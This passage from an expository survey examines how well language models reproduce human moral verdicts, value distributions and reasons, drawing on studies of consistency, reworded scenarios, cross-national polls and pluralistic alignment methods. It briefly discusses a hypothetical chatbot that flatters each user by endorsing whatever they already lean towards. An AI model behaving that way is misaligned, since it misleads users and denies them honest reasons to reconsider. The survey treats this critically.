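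Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, correlating each model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. The typical correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings were almost identical from one run to the next (0.997), but a model can rank the statements consistently and still rank them unlike anyone in the sample. The study included only 35 people, so it can't rule out that other people would rank the statements more like the models do.

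GPT-5.1 did not rank its priorities consistently. Two of its rankings under the same prompt typically had a correlation of 0.47. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the correlation between its average rankings under different wordings was 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. They used only three runs per wording, but random variation between runs alone would have left a correlation of about 0.7, so the wording must have had a large effect.

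These results seem to conflict with the near absence of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, but the tasks are very different. Putting 140 statements in order in a single reply is much harder than choosing between two outcomes, and many moral principles are appealing enough that it is hard to rank one above another. A model can also avoid cycles under one wording and still rank the same principles differently under another.

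### Averages that no population could have

Checking for logical consistency can also reveal errors in simulated opinions, even without survey data for comparison. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate from 1 to 6 how harmful various claims could be to particular groups. The models answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men's average rating is 2 and women's is 4, the average for both together can't be 5, whatever the shares of men and women.

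A stricter version requires the same mixture of men and women for every claim. Take two invented claims:

| | Men | Women | Average person | Implied share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Claim 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.8 | 10% |

Each average lies between the ratings for men and women, but no single population could produce both, because one average requires a population that is half male and the other a population that is nine-tenths female.

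Neumann and colleagues tested six models on four divisive topics, including abortion and illegal immigration, using four prompts for the average person. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt were compatible with the average person's rating lying between men's and women's ratings for at least 80% of the claims. Only 19 were compatible with the average person's ratings being one fixed mixture of men's and women's ratings.

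Some of these failures probably reflect small differences between the model's ratings for men and women more than faulty logic. If a model gave men, women and the average person essentially the same rating, random variation would put the average person in the middle only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and several other models did understate gender differences on divisive topics. The test for a fixed mixture accounts for random variation better, because the researchers compare the model's answers with random draws from such a mixture. "Average person" is also vague. A model may take it to mean a typical internet user or a neutral observer, whose answer needn't fall between those of men and women.

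Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on people's average ratings of 40 claims. On the other claims, the gap between the model's ratings for men and women matched the researchers' expectations and the human data on every topic they tested. But the model's average rating for people overall fell between its ratings for men and women in only 19% of tests, compared with 44% for ordinary prompting. Fine-tuning improved the differences between the groups without making the overall average consistent with the group ratings.

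### One view or a whole population's views

A model can pass all these consistency tests even if no group of people shares its values, because the tests only compare its answers with one another. A model that always maximised total welfare, for instance, would give the same verdict when a question was reworded or framed in opposite ways, and it would accept what follows from its principle. In Temkin's example, it would let a young person die to spare several billion people a very slight impairment, which few people would accept.

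The opposite problem arises for a model that mirrors a population. Suppose 60% of a country approve of euthanasia and 40% disapprove, and a model reproduces this by approving in 60% of its replies. If two users ask it the same question, the chance that they get contradictory answers is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. The chance that it gives the same verdict on five paraphrases is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%. Each person in the country may be perfectly consistent, but a model that draws every answer anew from the whole population is not.

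Whether a model counts as consistent depends on the measure. If a model assigns 60% to approval under every wording, Moore and colleagues would give it a perfect score, because that figure doesn't change. It would usually fail Ceron and colleagues' test, because 18 approvals in 30 answers are not a clear leaning. Moore and colleagues also note that consistency isn't always desirable, for example when a model has to represent many different users.

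A model can avoid contradicting itself within a conversation by answering as one member of the population throughout, as FR-LLM's simulated respondents do within a questionnaire. Its views then change from one conversation to the next, and none of them is the model's own. An assistant could also separate its own judgment from its report of public opinion, giving the same judgment each time it is asked for one and reporting that 60% approve when asked about the country.

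## Whether models give the reasons that people give

Multiple-choice polls rarely ask people why they approve of something like euthanasia, so researchers who want to compare people's reasons with a model's need verdicts that people have explained in their own words. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) takes these verdicts from the Reddit forum that Nie and colleagues also used, where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone with two children asks whether it is okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. One commenter says that the children come first, and another says that family comes first.

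### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with the replies. Models tend to side with whoever is telling the story, and the posts may have been in their training data. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's usual framing, and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as forum material. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma.

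Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Each time, a model called the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and gave a reason. The error is the difference between how often people and the model called the behaviour acceptable. If people did so 60% of the time and the model did so 95% of the time, the error is 0.35.

The best single model, OpenAI's o1, had an average error of 0.23. GPT-4o-mini had 0.25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.29 and Llama 3 70B 0.31. Pooling the replies of all ten models lowered the error to 0.22. Errors were 0.27 to 0.29 with prompts that described a commenter's age and gender, or that described age, gender and politics inferred from the person's other Reddit activity.

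Predicting 50% for every dilemma would have done about as well as the models. The average error would be about 0.25, because the dataset has roughly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from an almost even split to near unanimity. The models were accurate when most people agreed, whereas the 50% guess would be off by about 0.45 on the most one-sided dilemmas. On the most divided dilemmas, the guess would be off by only about 0.05, but the GPT models were off by about 0.34 because they often gave the same verdict almost every time. Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness on divisive poll questions.

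Part of the error may come from the retelling, because the commenters had read the original posts. When 100 people were asked about the content of the two versions, such as who was telling the story and what the dispute was about, their answers mostly agreed. But the researchers didn't compare these readers' moral verdicts.

### The values behind the verdicts

To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a language model that lists the values expressed in a text. It produced 3,783 different expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". A program grouped similar expressions, GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the groups, and five people revised the result. Four of the five arrived at the same list of 60 values. The table shows some of these values and their share of all mentions.

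| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them far more heavily. The gap was smaller within single dilemmas, where the normalised entropy of the values (higher when mentions are spread more evenly) averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. Much of the variety in people's reasons therefore seems to come from raising different values in different dilemmas.

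The gap between people and models on the rarer values may be smaller than the table suggests. Values outside the top ten made up 65% of people's mentions and 18% of the models', so if both had mentioned the same number of values overall, those values would have been more than three times as common among people. Yet the largest excess that Russo and colleagues report is 41%, for inclusivity, followed by 19% for convenience and 16% for communication. The models probably mentioned more values overall, adding autonomy and care to many replies. The program that extracted the values may also have detected them more easily in the models' tidy prose than in blunt Reddit comments.

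### Steering with people's values

Russo and colleagues then tested whether giving a model people's values would also bring its verdicts closer to theirs. They call their method dynamic moral profiling. It starts with G₀, the share of all human mentions that each of the 60 values receives. For each topic t, it then fits a separate distribution,

G_t ~ Dirichlet(α G₀).

The Dirichlet distribution generates sets of shares that add up to 1. Here the sets vary around the overall shares, and a larger α keeps them closer. For each reply, the researchers draw a short profile from G_t, such as autonomy 0.5, family 0.3 and honesty 0.2, and tell the model to judge the dilemma by it. The profile contains only the priorities that people tend to have on that kind of topic, and no verdicts.

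The average error fell from 22 percentage points for the pooled models to 8 for the steered model, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Always predicting an even split would also be off by about 5 points on those, but its average error across all the dilemmas would be higher than 8, so the steered model must have distinguished the dilemmas that divide people from those that don't. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the error fell from 24 points to 11. The ten most common values also fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%.

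This is better evidence of a link between values and verdicts than a match on verdicts alone. Different priorities seem to have led the model to different verdicts only where considerations conflict. But profiles based on the six moral foundations brought no improvement, so the gain depends on how the researchers describe the values. It also depends on α. The error was 8.0 points at their chosen value of 10, but 13.7 at 5 and 11.6 at 20. They didn't test profiles taken from the wrong topic, which would have shown how much people's actual priorities contributed.

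The method also draws a new profile for each reply, so it doesn't follow one person's priorities from dilemma to dilemma. In a variant for ordinary users, the model combines several profiles in one answer. A hundred people rated these answers somewhat better at reflecting several points of view (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them overall in only 51.6% of comparisons.

### Matching verdicts with different motives

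A model can also reach the same verdicts as people while explaining the behaviour differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character across these versions in the same order as people, but portrayed the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

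In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less closely tied to judgments of character than among people. A researcher who relied on such a model might underestimate how much people's opinion of a whistleblower depends on what they think the whistleblower stands to gain. The human ranking alone would not have shown this, just as an incompletely theorised agreement doesn't show people's separate reasons for it.

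### New meanings in nearly the same words

A model may rate an act the way people do because it weighs the features that make the act right or wrong, or because the description resembles familiar ones whose verdicts are well known. Two studies that used some of the same scenarios help distinguish these explanations.

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model rated each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral) after seeing 16 examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, and at more than 0.93 with those of each gender and age group in one of the papers. The researchers checked that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

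Dillion and colleagues called this result an anecdote. They suspected that moral scenarios are easy for a model because verdicts depend heavily on a few visible features, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did less well when intuitions competed. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

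Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions on the same scale, and had four models rate both versions ten times. One of the models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. These are some of the average ratings:

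| Original scenario | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Trying to find the owner of a briefcase | Its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

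In eight of the 30 scenarios, the change moved people's average rating to the other side of the scale. GPT-4o-mini's rating never changed sides. The results for all 30 scenarios were as follows:

| | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
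| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios can be reached with less moral judgment than it seems. People rated each of the 30 scenarios clearly bad or clearly good, with every average either below −1.9 or above 2.3. Giving every good act a 3 and every bad act a −3 would also produce a correlation of 0.99.

The reworded scenarios are a better test of whether a model applies a principle. Someone who supports the campaign because innocent people don't belong in prison has to reconsider when the prisoners are guilty. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating, so whether the convictions were just seems to have affected its answer less than the familiar idea of a campaign to free prisoners. The correlation Dillion and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that a model can predict how people judge familiar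 kinds of behaviour, but weak evidence that its ratings respond to what those judgments depend on.

The drop in correlation exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some of the new scenarios are absurd, such as closing a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. People gave many of them middling ratings, which are harder to match than clear ones. A model might also have read "shave" as a misspelling of "shame", although the instructions warned that odd wording was intentional. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings more than half as much as people did, and all four models are now old. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models confuse opposites less often, so current ones may well do better.

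A high correlation can also hide exaggeration, as when GPT-4o overstated how strongly Americans' opinions are linked. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with those of GPT-4o and an older model. The correlations were high, yet ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. It tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

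### Comparisons with national populations

The people who rated the reworded scenarios all lived in the United States. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with populations around the world. They used 13 questions, shared by the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, about whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or political violence can be justified.

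For each country, the model answered every question ten times in each language that people there had used to take the survey. The researchers weighted the languages by how many people had used them, so the model's score for Switzerland is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

The model's answers varied with the language but did not reliably follow local opinion. They were closest to the views of people in English-speaking and Western European countries, and the errors depended on the subject. The model gave nearly the lowest possible rating in every language to dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes and wrongly claiming benefits, and was stricter on these than people in most countries. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex differed much less between countries than people's did, and stayed within the range typical of Western countries.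 Vicario and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether this made the model stricter or more lenient than people elsewhere.

The model was generally more accepting of political violence than people, who reject it nearly everywhere. A general respect for law and order would not explain why it was too lenient here but too strict about an unpaid bus fare. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the answers depend on how the model interprets the term "political violence". It may have interpreted it as resistance to a dictatorship in some languages and as attacks on politicians in others. The model's reasons might have shown whether this was so, but the prompt told it to answer without comment. The study compares national averages and tests only one small model, so it provides little evidence of how well stronger models match the range of opinion within a country.

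### Judging the reasoning itself

Researchers have mostly tested whether models reach the right verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as the answers of paid online workers. Thirty-three asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

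Snoswell and colleagues think this emphasis is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Researchers who combine a group's answers into one correct answer have to choose a method, and the resulting verdicts may be inconsistent with one another, as in the discursive dilemma. Snoswell and colleagues would rather hold a model to the standards that people in a pluralistic society apply to one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should back them with adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable. They propose assessing a justification step by step, checking whether it identifies the relevant features of the case, connects them to reasons, and reaches a conclusion that follows.

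They also object that nearly all test scenarios point out which facts matter. The review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. In the first, which used standard scenarios, GPT-4o did better than people without expertise on four of five parts of moral competence. In the second, the researchers wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. The same review reports that on MoReBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios with criteria written by experts, models met 77.5% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those for logical reasoning.

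In a *Nature* paper, the philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors, including researchers from Google DeepMind, draw a similar distinction between moral performance (producing appropriate answers) and moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter morally). According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, they propose testing models with questions that cannot have been in the training data, in several wordings and formats. They also propose varying both the relevant and the irrelevant facts of each case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Because norms differ between cultures, they suggest separate tests for different cultures. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future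 ones might be.

A test needs to include both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that shouldn't. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly moved in the study by Schröder and colleagues, so it might do very well on a test that changed only the day of the week. An erratic model might correctly change its verdict for the surprise party, but then wrongly change it again for the Tuesday.

These proposals are meant to test whether a model reasons well, rather than whether it reasons as a particular group does. If many people in a group reject a practice because they find it disgusting, a model simulating them should give disgust as a reason, even if a moral philosopher would consider it a poor one. Researchers can use the same method to test how well a model simulates a group by asking members of the group to judge the varied cases too, and scoring the model by how closely its changes of verdict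 match theirs.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A model's stated reason can sound right even if it played no part in the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among the 69 that tested whether models' verdicts depended on their justifications. The Reddit study prompted models to give the verdict first and then the rationale. When a model answers in that order without a hidden reasoning stage, its verdict is fixed before it writes any of the rationale.

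Having the model reason before it chooses does not settle the matter. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, Samway and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 models 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who is saved and who dies. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. Unless reasoning first also changed the choices, at least one of these accounts leaves out something that mattered to the choice.

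Researchers can check a stated reason by removing the fact it relies on and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had defended its rating of 3.86 for the prisoners' campaign by saying that the prisoners were innocent. Its rating of 3.81 for guilty prisoners would make that hard to believe, unless it could name some other merit in releasing the guilty. When a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake to see whether the verdict changes. The results of dynamic moral profiling suggest that values in the prompt can influence a verdict, but they don't show that the values a model mentions afterwards influenced it.

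But people also form their justifications partly after the fact. In experiments on moral dumbfounding, many people kept their verdicts after giving up their reasons for them. If people usually argue this way, a model that produces a verdict first and then the reasons people would give may be simulating them quite accurately. How the model produced its reasons may not matter for predicting what people will say in a debate.

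This reply weakens the objection but doesn't show that reasons and verdicts are as loosely connected in people as in models. *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared the values that people and models endorsed on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their judgments of concrete cases. These values explained only 17 to 38% of the variation in people's judgments, but they explained even less for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, at 1 to 10%, although both models were about as consistent as people within each questionnaire.

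A reason that someone finds only after making a judgment can still matter in later cases. Snoswell and colleagues argue that justifications are useful only if they express considerations that the speaker would also accept as binding in similar cases. Someone who objects to a trap for stray cats because animals suffer in it can expect to be asked whether they also object to a trap for rats. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, people condemned the cat traps and mildly approved of the rat traps, while GPT-4o-mini condemned both. The researchers count this as a failure to see a moral difference. If the objection is to animal suffering, though, the model applied it more consistently than people did. Its answers would still misrepresent people's views, whether people have a good reason to treat rats differently or simply like cats more.

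## What a model that matches polls can be used for

A model that condemns traps for rats as well as cats, as GPT-4o-mini did, would mislead a pollster, but it might suit someone who wants consistent advice about animal suffering. What a model has to get right depends on its use:

| Use | Answer distributions | Links between answers | Reasons | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a poll | Needed | Rarely needed | Not needed | Needed if the question is new |
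| Standing in for respondents | Needed | Usually needed | Needed in some studies | Needed to test new material |
| Advising a person | Background information | Needed for that person's own views | Needed | Needed |
| Representing a group in a decision | Useful but not enough | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### Forecasts and simulated respondents

Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure. The result of one vote is a marginal distribution, so a forecast with the right percentage is enough, even if the model gets the voters' reasons entirely wrong. Polls are also becoming more expensive and fewer people answer them, so Gong and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute.

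Forecasts can be wrong when a measure raises an issue that earlier polls did not. Suppose 60% of voters usually support borrowing for medical research, and a new measure would fund research that destroys embryos. A model that has learned only the usual level of support forecasts 60%. If a quarter of the usual supporters vote no because they object to destroying embryos, and the usual opponents also vote no, support is 45% and the measure fails.

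Small differences in accuracy between models may mean little, because the human distribution is itself an estimate, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In a random sample of 1,000 people who split evenly, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. A model that comes within 1 point of the poll may therefore be no closer to the public than one that misses it by 3.

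Researchers testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents may also need only marginals, for instance to spot a question that nearly everyone will answer the same way. Most other research needs the joint distribution. Williams and colleagues describe a model that gets the support for each of two policies right but misses that supporters of one tend to oppose the other. Suppose half of a population supports each policy, and four fifths of the people who support one oppose the other. Then 10% support both, but a model that treats the answers as unrelated would predict 25%. A party that relied on that prediction and combined the two policies in one programme would have far fewer committed supporters than it expected.

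Studies of persuasion depend on how people react to a text they have never seen. In the study by Bang and colleagues, Qwen's original personas reacted more than six times as strongly as real people, so a campaign that tested a text on them would greatly overestimate its effect.

### Advice and decisions

Snoswell and colleagues mention healthcare chatbots that advise on end-of-life decisions. Suppose a woman asks such a chatbot whether doctors should stop treating her dying father, and half of the public favours stopping in cases like his. She can't work out what to do from that figure. The answer may depend on what her father wanted, and a model that only reproduces the public's verdicts may respond without that information. Only three of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested whether models can detect when more information is needed.

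A match across all users can also hide what each user is told. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) distinguishes the distribution of replies over all users from the replies a person gets after expressing a view. If half the users lean towards stopping treatment and half towards continuing it, a chatbot that tells everyone to do what they already lean towards matches the public perfectly but never gives anyone a reason to reconsider.

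A group might let a model make decisions on its behalf. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models that decide for organisations and found that, in one domain, models with very different scores for following the organisation's decision process made about equally accurate decisions. For example, a housing association might give flats to the applicants in greatest need, who so far have mostly been large families. A model that has learned to favour large families would match nearly all the past decisions, so members who checked only its decisions would have no warning before it turned away someone applying alone who was seriously ill.

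A group's majority positions can contradict one another, so a model that votes with the majority on each question may commit the group to a set of policies that none of its members supports.

### The case for matching the distribution

Companies usually train models to fit the preferences of an average person, which treats disagreement as noise. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the disagreement is worth keeping, because many modern societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake and because unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Their measurements suggested that post-training moves models' answers further from the public's. On GlobalOpinionQA, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers was 0.37 for the base version of Llama 2 13B and 0.53 for the post-trained version.

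Matching polls appeals to developers partly because they can reflect a divided public without deciding who is right about abortion. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) therefore calls the approach descriptive. Some later work tries to reach the right distribution of answers by modeling the considerations people weigh. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a model writes perspectives for people from different demographic groups, each stressing matters such as economic security or moral responsibility. It then predicts the answers that go with each perspective and combines them. A better match with the polls doesn't show that people in those groups think this way.

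Somebody has to choose whose opinions a model should match, so matching polls is less neutral than it seems. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates, and objects that social inequalities shape the opinions a model would copy. A researcher who studies attitudes to domestic violence needs a simulation that reproduces the tolerance of wife-beating in Ziaei's Kenyan data, but a model that gave advice and reproduced that tolerance would tell some users that a man may be right to beat his wife.

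Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. But under their definition, an answer can count as reasonable because large parts of the population agree with it, so a common prejudice would qualify unless somebody excluded it. Whoever excluded it would be making the moral choice that matching polls was supposed to avoid.

A model has no poll results to match when nobody has asked the question yet. It can still predict what people would say, but the prediction has to account for how their existing views extend to the new case. Someone who defends matching polls and wants it to cover new cases therefore needs at least part of what a moral framework supplies.

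### What preferences leave out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as honesty or health that both describe and evaluate. The paper argues that researchers who don't know why people prefer something are unlikely to predict their preferences about new options in ways those people would endorse. The paper is mainly about the comparisons that companies use to train models, but a poll answer contains just as little about the reasons behind it.

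One proposal models a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs these judgments against each other as far as possible, and then chooses. In one example, someone must either stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may know which option is better for freedom and which is better for security but be unable to weigh one against the other, and a survey with two options would still record a preference.

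The answer to one question can also fail to predict the answer to another. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that produces copyrighted short stories, but still think, once they consider the writers, that companies shouldn't offer one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes a similar point about free speech. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, the rankings look like a difference in taste. They don't show that the first group cares about the search for truth and the second about human dignity, reasons the two groups could debate.

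Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that the people affected negotiate for each role, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Where people have not agreed on norms, a system could follow the ones they would agree on. A claim about what people would accept after fair negotiations is much harder to check than a poll forecast, because no event can refute it the way an election can refute a prediction about votes. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach to representing values as "still mostly theoretical".

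Another difficulty is that in experiments on moral dumbfounding, many people kept their verdicts after giving up their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify a choice even if they didn't cause it. Such reasons may be enough for a system that has to act defensibly, but they are less helpful for predicting opinion, because a reason that didn't produce one verdict may not predict the next.

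### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect people's considerations directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They define a value as a criterion that a person uses in a choice and does not see merely as a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

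The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three users: a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what to do, a parent who asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone who asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 first interviewed the participants. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask what they had paid attention to when making similar choices, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a values card that the participant could edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. One participant might want to help the girl make her own choice without pushing any agenda, and another might want to help her find people with more life experience.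 About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 then looked for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on the other, and wrote stories about people who moved from the old value to the new one. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. These values and arrows make up the moral graph.

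The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links. A value scores higher when arrows lead to it, especially from values with high scores. Suppose one arrow leads from value A to value B and another from B to C. B and C would tie in a simple count of arrows. With PageRank's usual settings, C gets about 47% of the total score, B 34% and A 18%, because C also benefits from the arrow that leads to B.

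The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Participants saw their own value next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed a value called Informed Autonomy. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method ranks values informed by relevant experience higher.

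Klingefjord and colleagues also report that participants endorsed cards written for another message about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%), and conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But a program had selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which makes agreement more likely. A card that suits abortion, homework and a riot equally well may also give little guidance on any of them. They left training a model on the graph to later work, so the trial doesn't show how such a model would behave.

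The method depends on people having fairly stable values that an interview can uncover. If they answer with whatever comes to mind, as Zaller and Feldman argued, a chatbot that keeps asking until it can fill in a card may help create the value it records. Interviewing the same people again a few weeks later would show whether they produce the same card.

People would also have to accept the ranking. The 89% who called their value's position fair is a marginal figure, so it doesn't show who disagreed. The other 11%, about 55 people, could be a random mixture or could mostly belong to one religious group that rejects the whole ranking. Participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as the others, which is reassuring, but that question was about the values they had submitted and voted for, not the ranking. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change of values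 look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Giving some participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction would measure this influence.

### When groups disagree about what counts

These approaches work least well when groups reason in different ways, rather than just giving different weights to the same considerations. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to offer a treatment made from embryonic stem cells. 70% of the people it serves weigh the suffering the treatment relieves against its cost and are in favour. The other 30% think that no benefit can justify destroying an embryo.

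If 70% of poll respondents support a medical treatment and 30% oppose it on moral grounds, a model that matches the poll will support the treatment in 70% of its replies. It would do the same if the 30% opposed the treatment only because it was too expensive. A hospital that relied on these percentages might cut the price to win over the opponents, which would not change their minds because their objection is moral.

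Following Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach would mean making the objection explicit and looking for norms that both groups could accept, such as telling patients where the cells come from and letting staff refuse to take part. If the groups can't agree, the authors see little wrong with each using its own AI system, provided that this does little harm to others. But people who regard an embryo as a person count it as one of those others. The two groups therefore disagree about whether the condition is met, and the proposal can't settle that without taking a side.

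An arrow in the moral graph requires only a majority. If the 70% think someone becomes wiser by moving from treating embryos as untouchable to weighing pros and cons, the minority's consideration ends up lower in the ranking, much as it would after a vote. Klingefjord and colleagues leave out conflicts they can't resolve, which were about 4% of cases. They concede that their method can't settle conflicts in which one side must lose, and suggest separate models or a vote.

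The share of unresolved conflicts is also small partly because participants were asked how a chatbot should respond to a person. People who disagree about abortion can agree that the chatbot should help the girl think, even if they disagree about what the law should allow.

Sorensen and colleagues describe another kind of pluralism for giving advice, in which a single reply presents all the reasonable views. Such a reply could tell a patient that some people object to the treatment because of the embryos, and let them decide. The hospital can't leave its own decision open this way, because it has to either offer the treatment or not.
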